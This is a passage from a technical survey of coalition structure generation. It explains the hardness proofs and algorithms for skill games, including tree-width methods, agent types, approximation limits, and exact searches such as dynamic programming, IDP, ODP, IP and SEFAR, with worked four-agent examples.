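4. The target r is 2.

If two piles split every subset, then for every skill each pile contains an agent who has it, so both teams can do the task and the partition earns 2. Conversely, if a partition earns at least 2, at least two of its teams have every skill. Adding all the other agents to one of these teams leaves two teams that still have every skill, so every subset has an element on each side. A fast algorithm for finding two such teams would therefore also solve set splitting quickly.

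The split works in the four-agent example if the only task is the one that needs coding, retrieval and verification. Agents a1 and a2 can code, a2 and a4 can retrieve, and a4 and a3 can verify. Linking each pair that shares a skill gives a path, a1–a2–a4–a3. Alternating agents along the path between two teams gives {a1,a4} and {a2,a3}. Neighbours are in different teams, so each team has one of the two agents with each skill. This works for a path of any length.

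It fails for a triangle, where there are three agents and each pair shares a different skill. Splitting them into two teams puts some pair together, and the other team then lacks the skill that pair shares, so the best partition earns 1.

Both cases are easy to judge by eye because only two agents have each skill. Set splitting stays NP-complete when no subset has more than three elements, so finding two complete teams is already hard when three agents have each skill. The proof also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find more than half of the best total, because such a method would distinguish games whose best total is 1 from games whose best total is 2.

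### Small tasks and scarce skills

The task in that proof needs as many skills as there are subsets. Bachrach and colleagues show that limiting tasks to a few skills does not make the problem easier, with the network construction they also use to determine when the core is empty. Each positive link between two agents becomes a task that needs one skill only the first agent has and one only the second has, and each negative link becomes a task that either agent can do alone. Each task is worth the absolute value of its link's weight.

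Let r be the sum of the absolute values of the numbers on the links. The full group does every task once, so it has total value r. If a partition separates two agents joined by a positive link, no team has both private skills, so the task's value is lost. If it separates two agents joined by a negative link, each of them can do the task, so its value is counted twice. The total value of a partition is therefore r minus the sum of the numbers on the links between its teams.

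For example, let x and y share a link of +3, and let z have a link of −2 to each of them. Then r = 7. The partition {x,y}, {z} earns 3 for the task that needs x and y and 4 for each of the other two tasks, for a total of 11. This equals r minus the sum of the links between the teams, 7 − (−4).

So a partition beats the full group exactly when the links between its teams have a negative total. The negative-cut problem concerns divisions into two sides, but a partition can have more teams, so the proof merges teams until two remain. Given a partition of three or more teams with a negative total, it merges the two teams whose links to each other have the highest sum. If that sum is zero or more, removing it cannot raise the total. If it is negative, the sums for all the other pairs are negative too, and so is the remaining total. Repeating this step leaves two sides with a negative total.

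The published proof uses the question of whether a partition can earn at least r, but the answer is always yes because the full group earns exactly r. A small change from "at least r" to "more than r" fixes this, and the rest of the argument holds. The corrected proof shows that the problem is NP-complete even if all weights are positive, no task needs more than two skills and no skill belongs to more than two agents.

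Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues (2011), in *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games*, studied games in which a team earns the sum of the numbers on the links between its members. They proved that finding the best partition into teams is intractable even on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links and on which many other hard problems become manageable. The result applies to skill games too, because the total value in the skill game built from a network differs from the total in the network game by the same amount for every partition.

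When each agent assigns a number to every possible teammate and judges a team by the sum, maximizing everyone's total satisfaction is the network problem again. *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2025) reports that this is NP-hard even if every number is −1 or 1. Pairing agents by a maximum-weight matching, which a computer can find quickly, comes within a factor of n of the best total, because the links inside the best partition can be sorted into at most n sets of disjoint pairs, and at least one of those sets has at least 1/n of the total value. Finding the exact best total is still NP-hard when teams have at most three agents, according to *Exact Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Forming Coalitions of Constrained Maximum Size* (2025).

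### One task and two agents per skill

If there is one task and at most two agents have each skill, at most two teams can be complete. Bachrach and colleagues give a simple test for whether two can be. If only one agent has some required skill, the best partition earns 1. Otherwise, each skill links two agents, and two complete teams are possible exactly when the resulting network is bipartite, meaning that the agents can be split into two groups with every link running between the groups.

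A computer can check this by putting one agent from each connected part of the network on the left, its neighbours on the right, their neighbours on the left, and so on. If no agent has to go on both sides, the two sides are complete teams and the best partition earns 2. Otherwise the network contains a cycle of odd length, like the triangle, and the best partition earns 1. The running time grows in proportion to the number of agents and skills.

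Coalition structure generation is NP-complete with a single task when up to three agents can have each skill. It is also NP-complete with many tasks, even when at most two agents have each skill.

### Skills that agents share only locally

Bachrach and colleagues also found a fast method for games with few tasks and a skill graph that is close to a tree. The skill graph is a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. Each agent is a vertex, and each skill is a hyperedge that joins all the agents who have it.

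A tree decomposition describes how nearly such a graph resembles a tree. It consists of groups of agents, called bags, arranged as the nodes of a tree. Two conditions must hold:

- for every skill, some bag contains all the agents who have it;
- the bags that contain any given agent form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag, though most authors subtract one from this size. The tree-width of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. The path a1–a2–a4–a3 has the bags {a1,a2}, {a2,a4} and {a4,a3} in a row, so its tree-width is 2. The triangle needs all three agents in one bag, so its tree-width is 3. If 40 agents share a skill, the tree-width is at least 40.

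The method treats a partition as a colouring, in which agents of the same colour form a team. Suppose there are m tasks and at most d′ agents have any one skill. Each task can then pay at most d′ times, so at most d = d′ × m teams earn anything, and d colours are enough. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds a tree decomposition of the skill graph.
2. It picks a plan, which assigns each of the d teams a set of tasks to complete.
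3. For each skill and each team whose planned tasks need that skill, it requires at least one of the agents with the skill to have that team's colour.
4. For each bag, it lists the colourings of the agents in the bag that meet these requirements. This is possible because all the agents with a given skill appear together in some bag.
5. It works through the tree and discards any colouring that gives a shared agent a different colour from every remaining colouring of a neighbouring bag. If a colouring survives in every bag, the surviving colourings combine into a partition that carries out the plan.
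6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 for every plan and keeps the most valuable one that works.

In the path example with one task and two colours, suppose that the plan has both teams do the task. The coding requirement allows only the two colourings of the bag {a1,a2} in which a1 and a2 differ. The other two bags likewise require a2 to differ from a4, and a4 from a3. If a1 is red, then a2 is blue, a4 is red and a3 is blue, which gives the partition {a1,a4}, {a2,a3}. The triangle has a single bag with eight colourings, and each gives some pair of agents the same colour, which leaves one team without a required skill.

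The total running time is at most

f(w) × p(n, k) + O(2ᵐᵈ × n × k² × d²ᵈ),

where the first term is the cost of finding a decomposition of width w, for some function f and polynomial p. With fixed m, d and w, the second term only doubles when the number of agents doubles. This makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in the number of tasks and the tree-width together.

The constants are enormous, though. With three tasks and three agents per skill, d = 9, so the factor 2ᵐᵈ is 2²⁷, about 134 million, and d²ᵈ is 9¹⁸, about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Their product is about 2 × 10²⁵, and that many steps would take more than 600 million years at a billion steps a second, even before multiplying by n × k².

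A careful program could do far better than this bound. Teams are interchangeable, so only 11,440 of the 134 million plans differ by more than the order of the teams. If no bag has more than three agents, each bag has at most 9³ = 729 colourings, and comparing two neighbouring bags takes at most 531,441 checks. Multiplying the number of plans by the number of checks then gives about 6 × 10⁹. Bachrach and colleagues report no experiments, so their work doesn't show how fast the method is in practice.

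The limit on the number of tasks is essential because the skill graph records only which agents share a skill. The construction that can express any characteristic function gives each skill to only one agent, so its skill graph has no links between agents and a tree-width of 1. Finding the best partition is still as hard as it is for any game. Bachrach and colleagues expect low tree-width where geography limits who shares a skill, as with sensors that cover neighbouring areas. The method is ruled out when a skill is common, such as coding, which half the agents may have.

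### Many agents of a few types

Common skills are no obstacle if many agents are alike. Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, assume that agents fall into k types, and that agents of the same type are interchangeable in every coalition. The value of a coalition then depends only on how many agents of each type it has. Let f(a₁, …, aₖ) be the most that a₁ agents of type 1, a₂ agents of type 2 and so on can earn in total. If there are no agents, f is 0. Otherwise, it is the largest value of

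v(b₁, …, bₖ) + f(a₁ − b₁, …, aₖ − bₖ)

over all possible non-empty teams with b₁ agents of type 1, b₂ agents of type 2 and so on. A computer fills in a table of f from the smallest groups to the largest and records the best team at each entry, so that it can read off the partition at the end. This technique, called dynamic programming, works for any characteristic function, whether or not it comes from a skill game.

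With ten firefighters, ten medics and ten stretcher-carriers, the table has 11³ = 1,331 entries, and filling it takes fewer than 300,000 comparisons, although the 30 agents can form more than a billion coalitions.

For n agents of k types, the general bound is O(nᵏ × time(v) + n²ᵏ), where time(v) is the time needed to look up one coalition's value. This is polynomial for a fixed number of types, but it is not fixed-parameter tractable because k is in the exponent. Agents with the same skills are interchangeable, so s skills give at most 2ˢ types, and the bound is also polynomial when the number of skills is fixed. Three skills allow seven types of agent with at least one skill. If 98 agents are spread evenly among those types, the table has about 170 million entries, and filling it takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ comparisons.

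When there are few skills, an older theorem gives a better guarantee than this. A team needs at most one agent for each skill it covers, so it is enough to consider teams in which every member adds a skill that the others lack. The number of such kinds of team depends only on the number of skills. Choosing how many teams of each kind to form, given the number of agents of each type, is an integer program with one unknown per kind of team. Any agents left over can join any team without lowering its value. Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that such programs can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of unknowns, with an exponent that does not grow with that number. Finding the best partition is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of skills for skill games in which completing more tasks never lowers a team's value.

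| Skills | Agent types with at least one skill | Power of n in the agent-type bound | Kinds of team to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 97 |
| 5 | 31 | 62 | 812 |

Both methods need the agents' types as input. Without a list of skills, finding the types can be much harder than using them. Aziz and de Keijzer consider games in which every coalition of more than half the agents wins, every smaller one loses, and exactly one coalition of half the agents also wins. The members of that coalition are one type and everyone else is the other. With 20 agents, there are 184,756 coalitions of ten, and an algorithm that can only query coalition values has to try about half of them on average. In general, the number of queries grows like 2ⁿ/√n, even for randomised algorithms. Skill games avoid this difficulty because grouping the agents by skill set always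 gives a valid list of types, though it may be longer than necessary.

### Specialists, and agents who choose their own teams

The problem is also easy when every agent has exactly one skill. In *Nash Stability in Hedonic Skill Games*, Gourvès and Monaco (2024) repeatedly form a team from the remaining agents, taking one for each skill still available. With five coders, three retrievers and two verifiers, this produces two teams with all three skills, one team with a coder and a retriever, and two coders working alone. The number of teams that can complete a task is at most the number of agents with its scarcest skill. This partition reaches that limit for every task, so it is optimal whatever the tasks are worth.

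If every task needs only one skill, putting each agent in a team alone is optimal, but Gourvès and Monaco prove that the problem is NP-hard if only two teams are allowed. The network construction suggests why. Each link is a task that needs one skill, which only the agents at its two ends have, so the task counts twice when they are in different teams. The best two teams therefore split the network so that the most links run between them, which is the NP-hard maximum-cut problem.

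Gourvès and Monaco mainly study agents who choose their own teams. A team divides each task's weight equally among the required skills, and each skill's share equally among the members who have it. An arrangement is Nash stable if no agent can gain by moving to another team or working alone. Sometimes no such arrangement exists. Suppose a task worth 2 needs two skills, and one agent has both while a second has only one. The first agent earns 2 alone and 1.5 if they work together, while the second earns nothing alone and 0.5 if they work together. The first agent therefore keeps leaving, and the second keeps following.

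A partition can be stable, in the sense that no agent gains by moving alone, and still be far from the best. Suppose a task worth 1 needs a coder and a verifier, and there are n/2 of each. If everyone is in one team, the total is 1, and nobody gains by leaving because a lone agent earns nothing. Splitting into coder-verifier pairs would earn n/2, and a coder and a verifier who could leave together would gain from doing so. If the task instead needs three skills and everyone works alone, no single move completes a team, so the agents can be stuck at a total of 0.

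### How close fast methods can come

In a single-task game, the number of complete teams cannot exceed the number of agents with the scarcest required skill. In the triangle, that limit is 2 and the best partition earns 1. In some other games, the limit can always be reached. Aziz and de Keijzer consider agents who each control one link of a network, where a team earns 1 if its links connect a start to a destination. This becomes a single-task game if each cut, a set of links whose removal separates the start from the destination, is treated as a skill that all its links have. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of routes that share no links equals the size of the smallest cut, and a standard network-flow algorithm finds these routes quickly.

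Random assignment does surprisingly well for single-task games in general. Suppose a task needs 20 skills and 60 agents have each skill, so there can be at most 60 complete teams. If every agent joins one of 12 teams at random, a given team lacks a given skill with probability (11/12)⁶⁰, or about 0.5%. With 20 skills, the chance that a team is incomplete is at most about 11%, so more than ten of the 12 teams should be complete on average.

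Feige, Halldórsson and colleagues (2003), in *Approximating the domatic number*, studied how to divide a network into as many dominating sets as possible. A set of points is dominating if every point outside it has a neighbour inside it. This is a single-task skill game in which each point is an agent and also stands for a skill that it shares with its neighbours, so a dominating set is a team with every skill. If δ is the smallest number of neighbours any point has, the network can be divided into at most δ + 1 dominating sets. Feige and colleagues showed how to find about (δ + 1)/ln n of them in polynomial time, where n is the number of points. This is within a factor of about ln n of the best possible. For 1,000 points, ln n is about 7.

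*Approximation thresholds for combinatorial optimization problems* explains that no fast method can do substantially better in the worst case unless every problem in NP has an algorithm with running time n^O(log log n), barely more than polynomial. Ruling out such algorithms takes a weaker assumption than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The limit applies to single-task games in general because they include the dominating-set problem. *Optimally Approximating the Coverage Lifetime of Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) proves the same ln n limit for the similarly structured problem of scheduling groups of sensors to take turns covering an area.

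In weighted voting games, which are threshold skill games, the approximation limit is a factor of 2. Aziz and de Keijzer reach it by taking the agents in any order, adding them to a team until its votes meet the quota, and then starting the next team. If no agent has more votes than the quota, every team has less than twice the quota. So if the method produces c − 1 winning teams and one losing team, the total vote is less than 2c − 1 times the quota, and even the best partition has at most 2c − 2 winning teams. With a quota of 10 and agents with 9, 9, 1 and 1 votes, taken in that order, the method puts the two large agents together and forms one winning team, although two are possible.

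They also prove that a guarantee better than a factor of 2 is impossible unless P = NP. If the quota is half the total vote, two teams can win only if the votes can be split into two equal sums, and deciding whether they can is NP-complete.

### Skill levels and limited resources

In all these results, an agent either has a skill or lacks it. Tran-Thanh and colleagues instead give each agent a skill vector, which lists its level in each skill. A coalition's vector is the sum of its members' vectors, and the coalition's value depends on how far this sum is from a set of vectors that are good enough to achieve the goals. Two half-competent welders can thus replace one competent welder. Adding levels this way makes sense for lifting capacity but less so for a diagnosis. Gourvès and Monaco mention a different model, hedonic expertise games, in which a team's level in a skill is that of its best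 member.

The skill-vector model can also express any characteristic function. Tran-Thanh and colleagues give the agents orthogonal vectors, so that every coalition has a different sum, and choose one goal point that is a different distance from each sum. The distance then identifies the coalition, so the value function can assign each coalition any value. As with skill games, this generality is of little practical use unless the value function has a short description.

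Tran-Thanh and colleagues report solving games with 500 agents, but they solved an easier problem than finding a partition. They let the solver choose fractions of coalitions, provided that each agent's fractions add up to at most 1. In the triangle, the solver can choose each of the three pairs at a fraction of one half and earn 1.5, while a partition earns only 1. The fractional total is an upper limit on what any partition can earn. Turning the fractional solution into a partition would require a further search, which they describe but did not test.

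Choosing fractions directly would require a variable for each of the 2⁵⁰⁰ coalitions. The solver instead works on an equivalent problem, which assigns each agent a payment and minimizes the total while giving every coalition's members at least the coalition's value. It starts with a few coalitions and sets the payments, then adds the coalition whose value most exceeds its members' payments. It repeats these steps until no coalition's value exceeds its members' payments. The final payments have the smallest total that leaves no group a reason to break away. In the triangle they total 1.5, which is more than any partition earns, so no division of the earnings is stable.

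The test games had five skills and between 100 and 500 agents, with skill levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The goal was a level of at least 1 in every skill, and a coalition's value fell with its straight-line distance from that goal. With 500 agents, the solver added about 750 coalitions and finished in less than an hour on a desktop computer. The tests used 50 random games at each of the three smaller sizes but only ten each at 400 and 500 agents.

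These games are easier to solve than the number of agents suggests. The method relies on the goal set being convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable vectors is also acceptable. A goal set that offered a choice between two different jobs would usually not be convex. Tran-Thanh and colleagues also report similar results for other measures of distance. If the distance is the sum of the shortfalls, a coalition earns the smaller of its level and 1 for each skill. Merging coalitions then never raises the total, so it is always optimal for every agent to work alone.

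Skills and skill levels are never used up, so one coder counts towards every task a team performs. Resource-based models drop that assumption. In threshold task games, each agent has a weight, and a coalition earns the value of the best task whose threshold its combined weight meets. In *Threshold task games*, Gal, Nguyen and colleagues give efficient algorithms for finding approximately optimal partitions. In *Optimising Social Welfare in Multi-Resource Threshold Task Games*, Habib, Polukarov and Gerding allow several kinds of resource and let agents divide their resources among teams. They prove that the problem is NP-hard by reduction from the bounded multidimensional knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable selection of items within several capacity limits. They also translate their problem into knapsack problems so that existing knapsack methods apply.

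Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne introduced coalitional resource games, which have no total payoff to maximize. Each agent has its own goals and a stock of resources, and a coalition succeeds if its pooled resources can achieve at least one goal for every member. *Resource Task Games* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to tasks that agents can complete to different degrees. In one example, three power plants can supply 40, 60 and 100 gigawatt-hours, and a company pays each plant in a coalition for the coalition's combined sales, up to 100. Newman and colleagues study stability, judging a coalition by what its members can guarantee themselves whatever outsiders do. Merging two coalitions never lowers that guarantee, because everyone can keep the same commitments, so if any partition is stable, the full group is stable too.

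## Exact search over all partitions: how the algorithms work and what they guarantee

The fast methods for skill games rely on a short description of the game, such as a few skills, a few agent types or a tree-like skill graph. If instead any coalition may have any value, and an algorithm can learn v(C) only by looking it up, the algorithm must look up all 2ⁿ − 1 values to be certain of the best partition, because any coalition it skips could be worth more than all the others together.

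Deciding whether some partition earns at least q is NP-complete in this setting. Rahwan and colleagues summarise the proof, published by Sandholm's group, which starts from set packing, the problem of deciding whether a given family of sets includes q disjoint sets. The proof treats each element as an agent and gives a coalition a value of 1 if it belongs to the family and 0 otherwise. If the family has q disjoint sets, they can form q coalitions worth 1 each, and any remaining agents can form one more. Conversely, a partition worth at least q contains at least q coalitions from the family, and these are disjoint because they belong to the same partition.

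The hardness again depends on the input being short. If the input is the complete list of coalition values, an algorithm that takes about 3ⁿ steps runs in polynomial time, as *GRASP for the Coalition Structure Formation Problem* (2010) points out, because 3ⁿ is roughly the list's length raised to the power 1.58.

### Dynamic programming

D. Y. Yeh published the algorithm in 1986. It works out f(C), the most that the members of C can earn if they may split into teams, for every coalition C. A single agent has f(C) = v(C). For larger coalitions, f(C) is the larger of

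- v(C), the value of staying together, and
- the highest value of f(C′) + f(C \ C′) over all ways to split C into two non-empty parts, C′ and the rest.

When splitting C, the algorithm needs to consider only splits into two parts. If the best partition of C has several teams, any way of dividing those teams into two groups gives a partition of each group's members. Each of these must be a best partition of those members, because a better one would raise the total.

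Like the method for agent types, the algorithm works from the smallest groups to the largest. In the four-agent example, a1 and a3 each earn 0 alone, and a2 and a4 each earn 2. The table shows the rest of the run.

| Coalition | v(C) | Value of each split | f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1,a2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {a1,a3} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {a1,a4} | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| {a2,a3} | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| {a2,a4} | 11 | 4 | 11 |
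| {a3,a4} | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {a1,a2,a3} | 11 | 11, 7, 2 | 11 |
| {a1,a2,a4} | 11 | 11, 13, 4 | 13 |
| {a1,a3,a4} | 11 | 2, 11, 7 | 11 |
| {a2,a3,a4} | 11 | 4, 11, 13 | 13 |
| {a1,a2,a3,a4} | 11 | 13, 13, 13, 13, 4, 16, 22 | 22 |

The best split of the full group is {a1,a4} and {a2,a3}. Neither pair gains by splitting again, so the algorithm returns this partition.

The running time depends on the number of ways to split coalitions in two. In any split, each agent is in one part, in the other part or outside the coalition, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements of n agents. Some of these have an empty part, and the rest count each split twice because the two parts can swap places. That leaves (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2 splits, or 25 for four agents. For 20 agents there are about 1.7 billion splits, compared with 5 × 10¹³ partitions.

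The algorithm stores f(C) for all 2ⁿ − 1 coalitions. For 30 agents that is more than a billion numbers, or about 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Yeh's version also records the best split of every coalition, but a program can save that memory by recomputing the few splits it needs at the end. Each added agent triples the time and doubles the memory. Neither depends on the coalition values, and the algorithm produces no answer until it reaches the full group.

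### Splits that the algorithm can skip

Sandholm and colleagues drew the partitions as a graph, with the full group at the bottom and the partition where everyone works alone at the top. Level i holds the partitions with i teams. A line joins two partitions if splitting one team of the lower partition in two produces the upper one. Dynamic programming evaluates every upward step in this graph and then moves up from the bottom to the best partition.

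The algorithm can reach the partition {a1}, {a2,a3}, {a4} by splitting {a1,a2,a3}, {a1,a4} or {a2,a3,a4}. It needs only one route to each partition, so it can skip splits as long as every partition remains reachable.

ODP, short for optimal dynamic programming, numbers the agents and splits a coalition C into two parts only when C is the full group or when the lowest-numbered agent in each part comes before every agent outside C. It still finds the optimal value. Suppose the teams in a best partition are ordered by their lowest-numbered members and merged one at a time in that order. At each stage, the agents still outside all come after the lowest-numbered member of the team just added, so ODP evaluates the split that undoes each merger. The value it finds for the full group is therefore at least that of the best partition. It can't be higher, because every value ODP stores is the value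 of a real partition.

For four agents, ODP evaluates 13 of the 25 splits. It never splits {a2,a3,a4}, so it records 11 for that coalition instead of 13, but it still finds the partition {a1}, {a2,a3}, {a4}, worth 13, by splitting {a1,a2,a3}. For n agents, it evaluates (3ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/2 splits, about a third of them. Rahwan and his co-authors proved that no smaller selection of splits can reach every partition. Since each extra agent triples the work, ODP can handle about one more agent with the same amount of work.

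An earlier version, IDP (improved dynamic programming), chooses splits by size alone. It splits a coalition if the larger part has no more agents than there are outside the coalition, or if the coalition is the full group. IDP therefore never splits any other coalition with more than two thirds of the agents. The proof is similar, except that it always merges the two smallest teams. When at least three teams remain, the larger of those two is no bigger than any other team, so it has no more agents than there are outside the merged team. IDP needs more splits than ODP in larger games, but it treats all coalitions of the same size alike, which makes it easier to combine with a search that sorts partitions by team size.

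### Bounding whole groups of partitions

IP is an exact search algorithm named after integer partitions. An integer partition of n is a way to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, and IP uses it to describe the sizes of the teams. Four agents can form teams of sizes [4], [1,3], [2,2], [1,1,2] or [1,1,1,1]. For 20 agents there are only 627 integer partitions. In the integer-partition graph, each node is an integer partition, and an edge joins two nodes if splitting one number in the first into two gives the second.

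IP first finds the highest and the average value among coalitions of each size. Adding up the highest values for the sizes in a shape gives an upper bound on the value of every partition of that shape. Adding up the averages gives the exact average value of those partitions, because every coalition of a given size appears in the same number of them. The best partition of that shape is therefore worth at least the average.

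In the example, the highest values for sizes 1 to 4 are 2, 11, 11 and 11, and the averages are 1, 7, 11 and 11.

| Shape | Number of partitions | Average value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4] | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| [1,3] | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| [2,2] | 3 | 14 | 22 |
| [1,1,2] | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| [1,1,1,1] | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Some partition of shape [2,2] must be worth at least 14, so IP can discard [4], [1,3] and [1,1,1,1] without searching them. It searches [2,2] next and finds the partition worth 22. That exceeds the upper bound of 15 for [1,1,2], so the search ends after at most three of the 15 partitions.

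Within a shape, IP uses branch and bound, building partitions one team at a time and abandoning any that cannot beat the best found so far. Suppose it has found {a1,a3}, {a2,a4}, worth 16. If it next considers {a1,a2}, worth 2, the other pair can add at most 11, for a total of 13, so IP drops that branch. With {a1,a4} the total could reach 22, so it continues. At that point IP can guarantee that the partition worth 16 is at least 16/22, or 73%, of the best, since no shape has an upper bound above 22. IP is therefore an anytime algorithm, and it computes its guarantee from the actual values in the game.

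The bounds can also be nearly useless. Suppose a coalition earns 1 if it contains a1 and 0 otherwise. Every partition is worth 1, but the best coalition of every size is also worth 1, so a shape with k coalitions has an upper bound of k. IP can rule out only the shape with one coalition and has to search almost every other partition. Its worst-case running time is of order nⁿ, far above 3ⁿ, although it is often much faster in practice.

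### Combining the two methods

Rahwan and Nicholas Jennings saw that both methods move through the integer-partition graph. When IDP evaluates all the splits of coalitions of a given size, it opens the edges that represent splitting that number. It has fully searched every integer partition that open edges connect to the bottom node.

The hybrid algorithm IDP-IP runs IDP on coalitions of up to m agents, then uses IP to search the shapes that IDP did not reach. With eight agents and m = 3, IDP cannot reach [2,3,3]. IP searches that shape with f in place of v, so it values each pair and trio at the most its members can earn, either together or split up. Searching [2,3,3] once therefore also covers [1,1,3,3], [1,2,2,3] and every other shape that comes from splitting its teams. IDP-IP is pure IP when m is 1 and pure IDP when m is two thirds of the number of agents.

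The best m depends on the coalition values, which a user may know nothing about in advance. In *A Hybrid Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation*, Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings (2012) found that a bad choice could slow the search dramatically, and they also objected to having no answer until IDP finished. Their new version has no m and runs IDP and IP at once on a shared table of f values. When IP has chosen some teams, it checks the table for a better arrangement of the same agents. For example, if it has put a1 and a4 each alone, with values 0 and 2, the table gives 11 for the pair, so no optimal partition keeps both alone. IP also writes the best arrangements it finds into the table. ODP-IP, published in 2016, grew out of this design.

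Two later hybrids, ODSS (2020) and BOSS (2021), again combine IDP with IP. BOSS is designed to minimize the overlap between the two searches. All three hybrids depend heavily on IP pruning well, which Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024) criticize in *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search*. Their algorithm chooses in advance which coalitions to evaluate and adds a search through the graph of partitions.

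### How SEFAR chooses which sizes to split

IDP's rule about sizes is a fixed recipe. SEFAR, from November 2026, searches for a better one. Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, start from the fact that dynamic programming fully searches a shape as soon as one route connects it to the bottom point. Several routes may exist, and they differ in cost. A separate program, the preprocessor, finds the cheapest ones as follows:

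1. It estimates how long it takes to split all coalitions of each size, assuming that every split takes the same time.
2. It picks a shape, starting with those that have the most teams, and tests every set of sizes between 2 and n − 1 to find the cheapest set that connects the shape to the bottom point.
3. It crosses off every shape that this set also reaches, and repeats step 2 with the shapes that are left.
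4. It drops any set of sizes that is contained in another.

For n agents there are 2ⁿ⁻² − 1 non-empty sets to test, which is 262,143 for 20 agents. The result depends only on n, not on the coalition values, so the preprocessor runs once for each number of agents.

SEFAR then runs a separate process in parallel for each remaining set of sizes. With eight agents there are three processes. One splits coalitions of sizes 2, 7 and 8, another splits sizes 5 and 8, and the third splits sizes 2, 4 and 8. Together they reach all 22 shapes. The process for sizes 5 and 8 is needed only to reach [2,3,3], which can be formed by splitting the five in [3,5] or the six in [2,6]. Splitting every coalition of five takes 840 steps, compared with 868 for every coalition of six.

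As each process finishes a size, it discards the shapes it has reached and those whose upper bound does not beat the best partition found so far. The processes can share one table of values because entries only increase, and each new value is that of a real arrangement. The algorithm always finds an optimal partition because at least one process fully searches each shape that the bounds do not rule out.

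SEFAR's gain comes from running three processes in parallel. For eight agents without pruning, the slowest process evaluates 967 splits, fewer than ODP's 1,093 and IDP's 1,373, but the three together evaluate 2,271, about twice ODP's total. SEFAR's worst-case time is still of order 3ⁿ.

### What a partial search can guarantee

Sandholm and colleagues proved a guarantee for unfinished searches that holds in any game where no coalition has a negative value. Their algorithm first searches the two lowest levels of the graph, which hold the full group and every division into two teams. The best of these 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions (524,288 for 20 agents) is worth at least 1/n of the optimum.

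Every coalition appears in those two levels, either as the full group or alongside a second coalition of all the other agents. The best partition there is therefore worth at least as much as the best single coalition. An optimal partition has at most n coalitions, none worth more than that one, so it is worth at most n times as much as the best partition in the two levels. Improving this guarantee requires more search. For example, with at least three agents, if each earns 1 alone and every larger coalition earns 0, the optimum is n, but no partition in the two levels is worth more than 1.

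No other search of that size or smaller guarantees anything. An algorithm has to see every coalition in some partition, because an unseen one could be worth arbitrarily much. Suppose it skips m of the two-team partitions. Each has one team that contains a1. These m teams all overlap, so no partition can contain two of them, and the algorithm needs m other partitions to see them all. The largest of the m skipped teams without a1 does not fit into any of those other partitions, because it would have to lie strictly inside another skipped team without a1, and none of them is larger. The algorithm therefore needs at least m + 1 partitions to replace the m it skipped.

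Sandholm and colleagues suggest handling negative coalition values by subtracting the lowest value from all of them. This can change which partition is best, because a partition gains the shift once for each coalition it contains. Adding a fixed amount per agent instead raises every partition's total equally, so the best partition stays the same, but the guarantee applies to the shifted values, not the original ones.

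Checking one more partition, in which every agent works alone, improves the guarantee from 1/n to about 2/n. All the single-agent teams in the optimal partition have now appeared together, so they count as one group that is worth no more than the best partition seen. Every other team has at least two agents, so the optimum consists of at most n/2 groups, rounded up. The algorithm then continues down from the top level, gradually improving the guarantee.

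Viet Dung Dang and Jennings proposed a different order, which searches partitions with at least one very large team and guarantees one third of the optimum once it has covered every partition with a team of at least half the agents. Rahwan and colleagues later generalised both approaches by asking how few groups of teams are enough to make up any partition, if the teams in each group have already appeared together in a searched partition. To guarantee half the optimum for nine agents, their order has to search about 2,000 partitions, against 10,000 for Sandholm's and 21,000 for Dang and Jennings's, which is nearly all of the 21,147 possible partitions.

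These guarantees count the partitions searched and ignore the values found along the way. Travis Service and Julie Adams instead stop dynamic programming early and guarantee a constant fraction, 1/r, of the optimum. Their method takes three steps:

1. For every group of agents, find the most valuable single coalition inside it. This takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, since the answer is either the group itself or the answer for the group without one of its members.
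2. Run dynamic programming only on coalitions of at most n/r agents.
3. Choose the coalition C for which f(C) plus the best single coalition among the remaining agents is highest.

This works because the teams of an optimal partition can be divided into r groups with total values as equal as possible. The group with the highest total, G, has at least 1/r of the optimal value. If T is the most valuable team in G, any other group plus T must be worth at least as much as G, since otherwise moving T to that group would make the totals more equal. At least one of the r groups has no more than n/r agents, so dynamic programming has found the best arrangement of its members. If that group is G, this arrangement alone is worth at least 1/r of the optimum. Otherwise, T can be formed from the remaining agents, and adding it reaches the same bound.

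| Guaranteed share of the optimum | Approximate growth of the work |
|---|---|
| all of it | 3ⁿ |
| 1/2 | 2.83ⁿ |
| 1/3 | 2.38ⁿ |
| 1/4 | 2.09ⁿ |
| 1/5 or less | n × 2ⁿ |

The 2.83 in the second row comes from coalitions of half the agents, since there are almost 2ⁿ of them and each has about 2ⁿᐟ² splits. For 20 agents, n × 2ⁿ is about 21 million and 3ⁿ is about 3.5 billion, so accepting a guarantee of one fifth cuts the work by a factor of more than 100.

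No method that runs in time polynomial in n can give a guarantee for arbitrary coalition values, because it cannot look up every coalition. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) replaces the 3ⁿ table with greedy and convex optimisation over sparse vectors that represent partitions. Any guarantee for such a method must rely on some regularity in the values.

### Counting partitions by inclusion-exclusion

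If the values are small whole numbers, an exact method can find the best partition by counting, in about 2ⁿ steps. Suppose we only want to know whether four agents can form two pairs that each have all three skills. In the example, the pairs that do are {a1,a4}, {a2,a3} and {a2,a4}.

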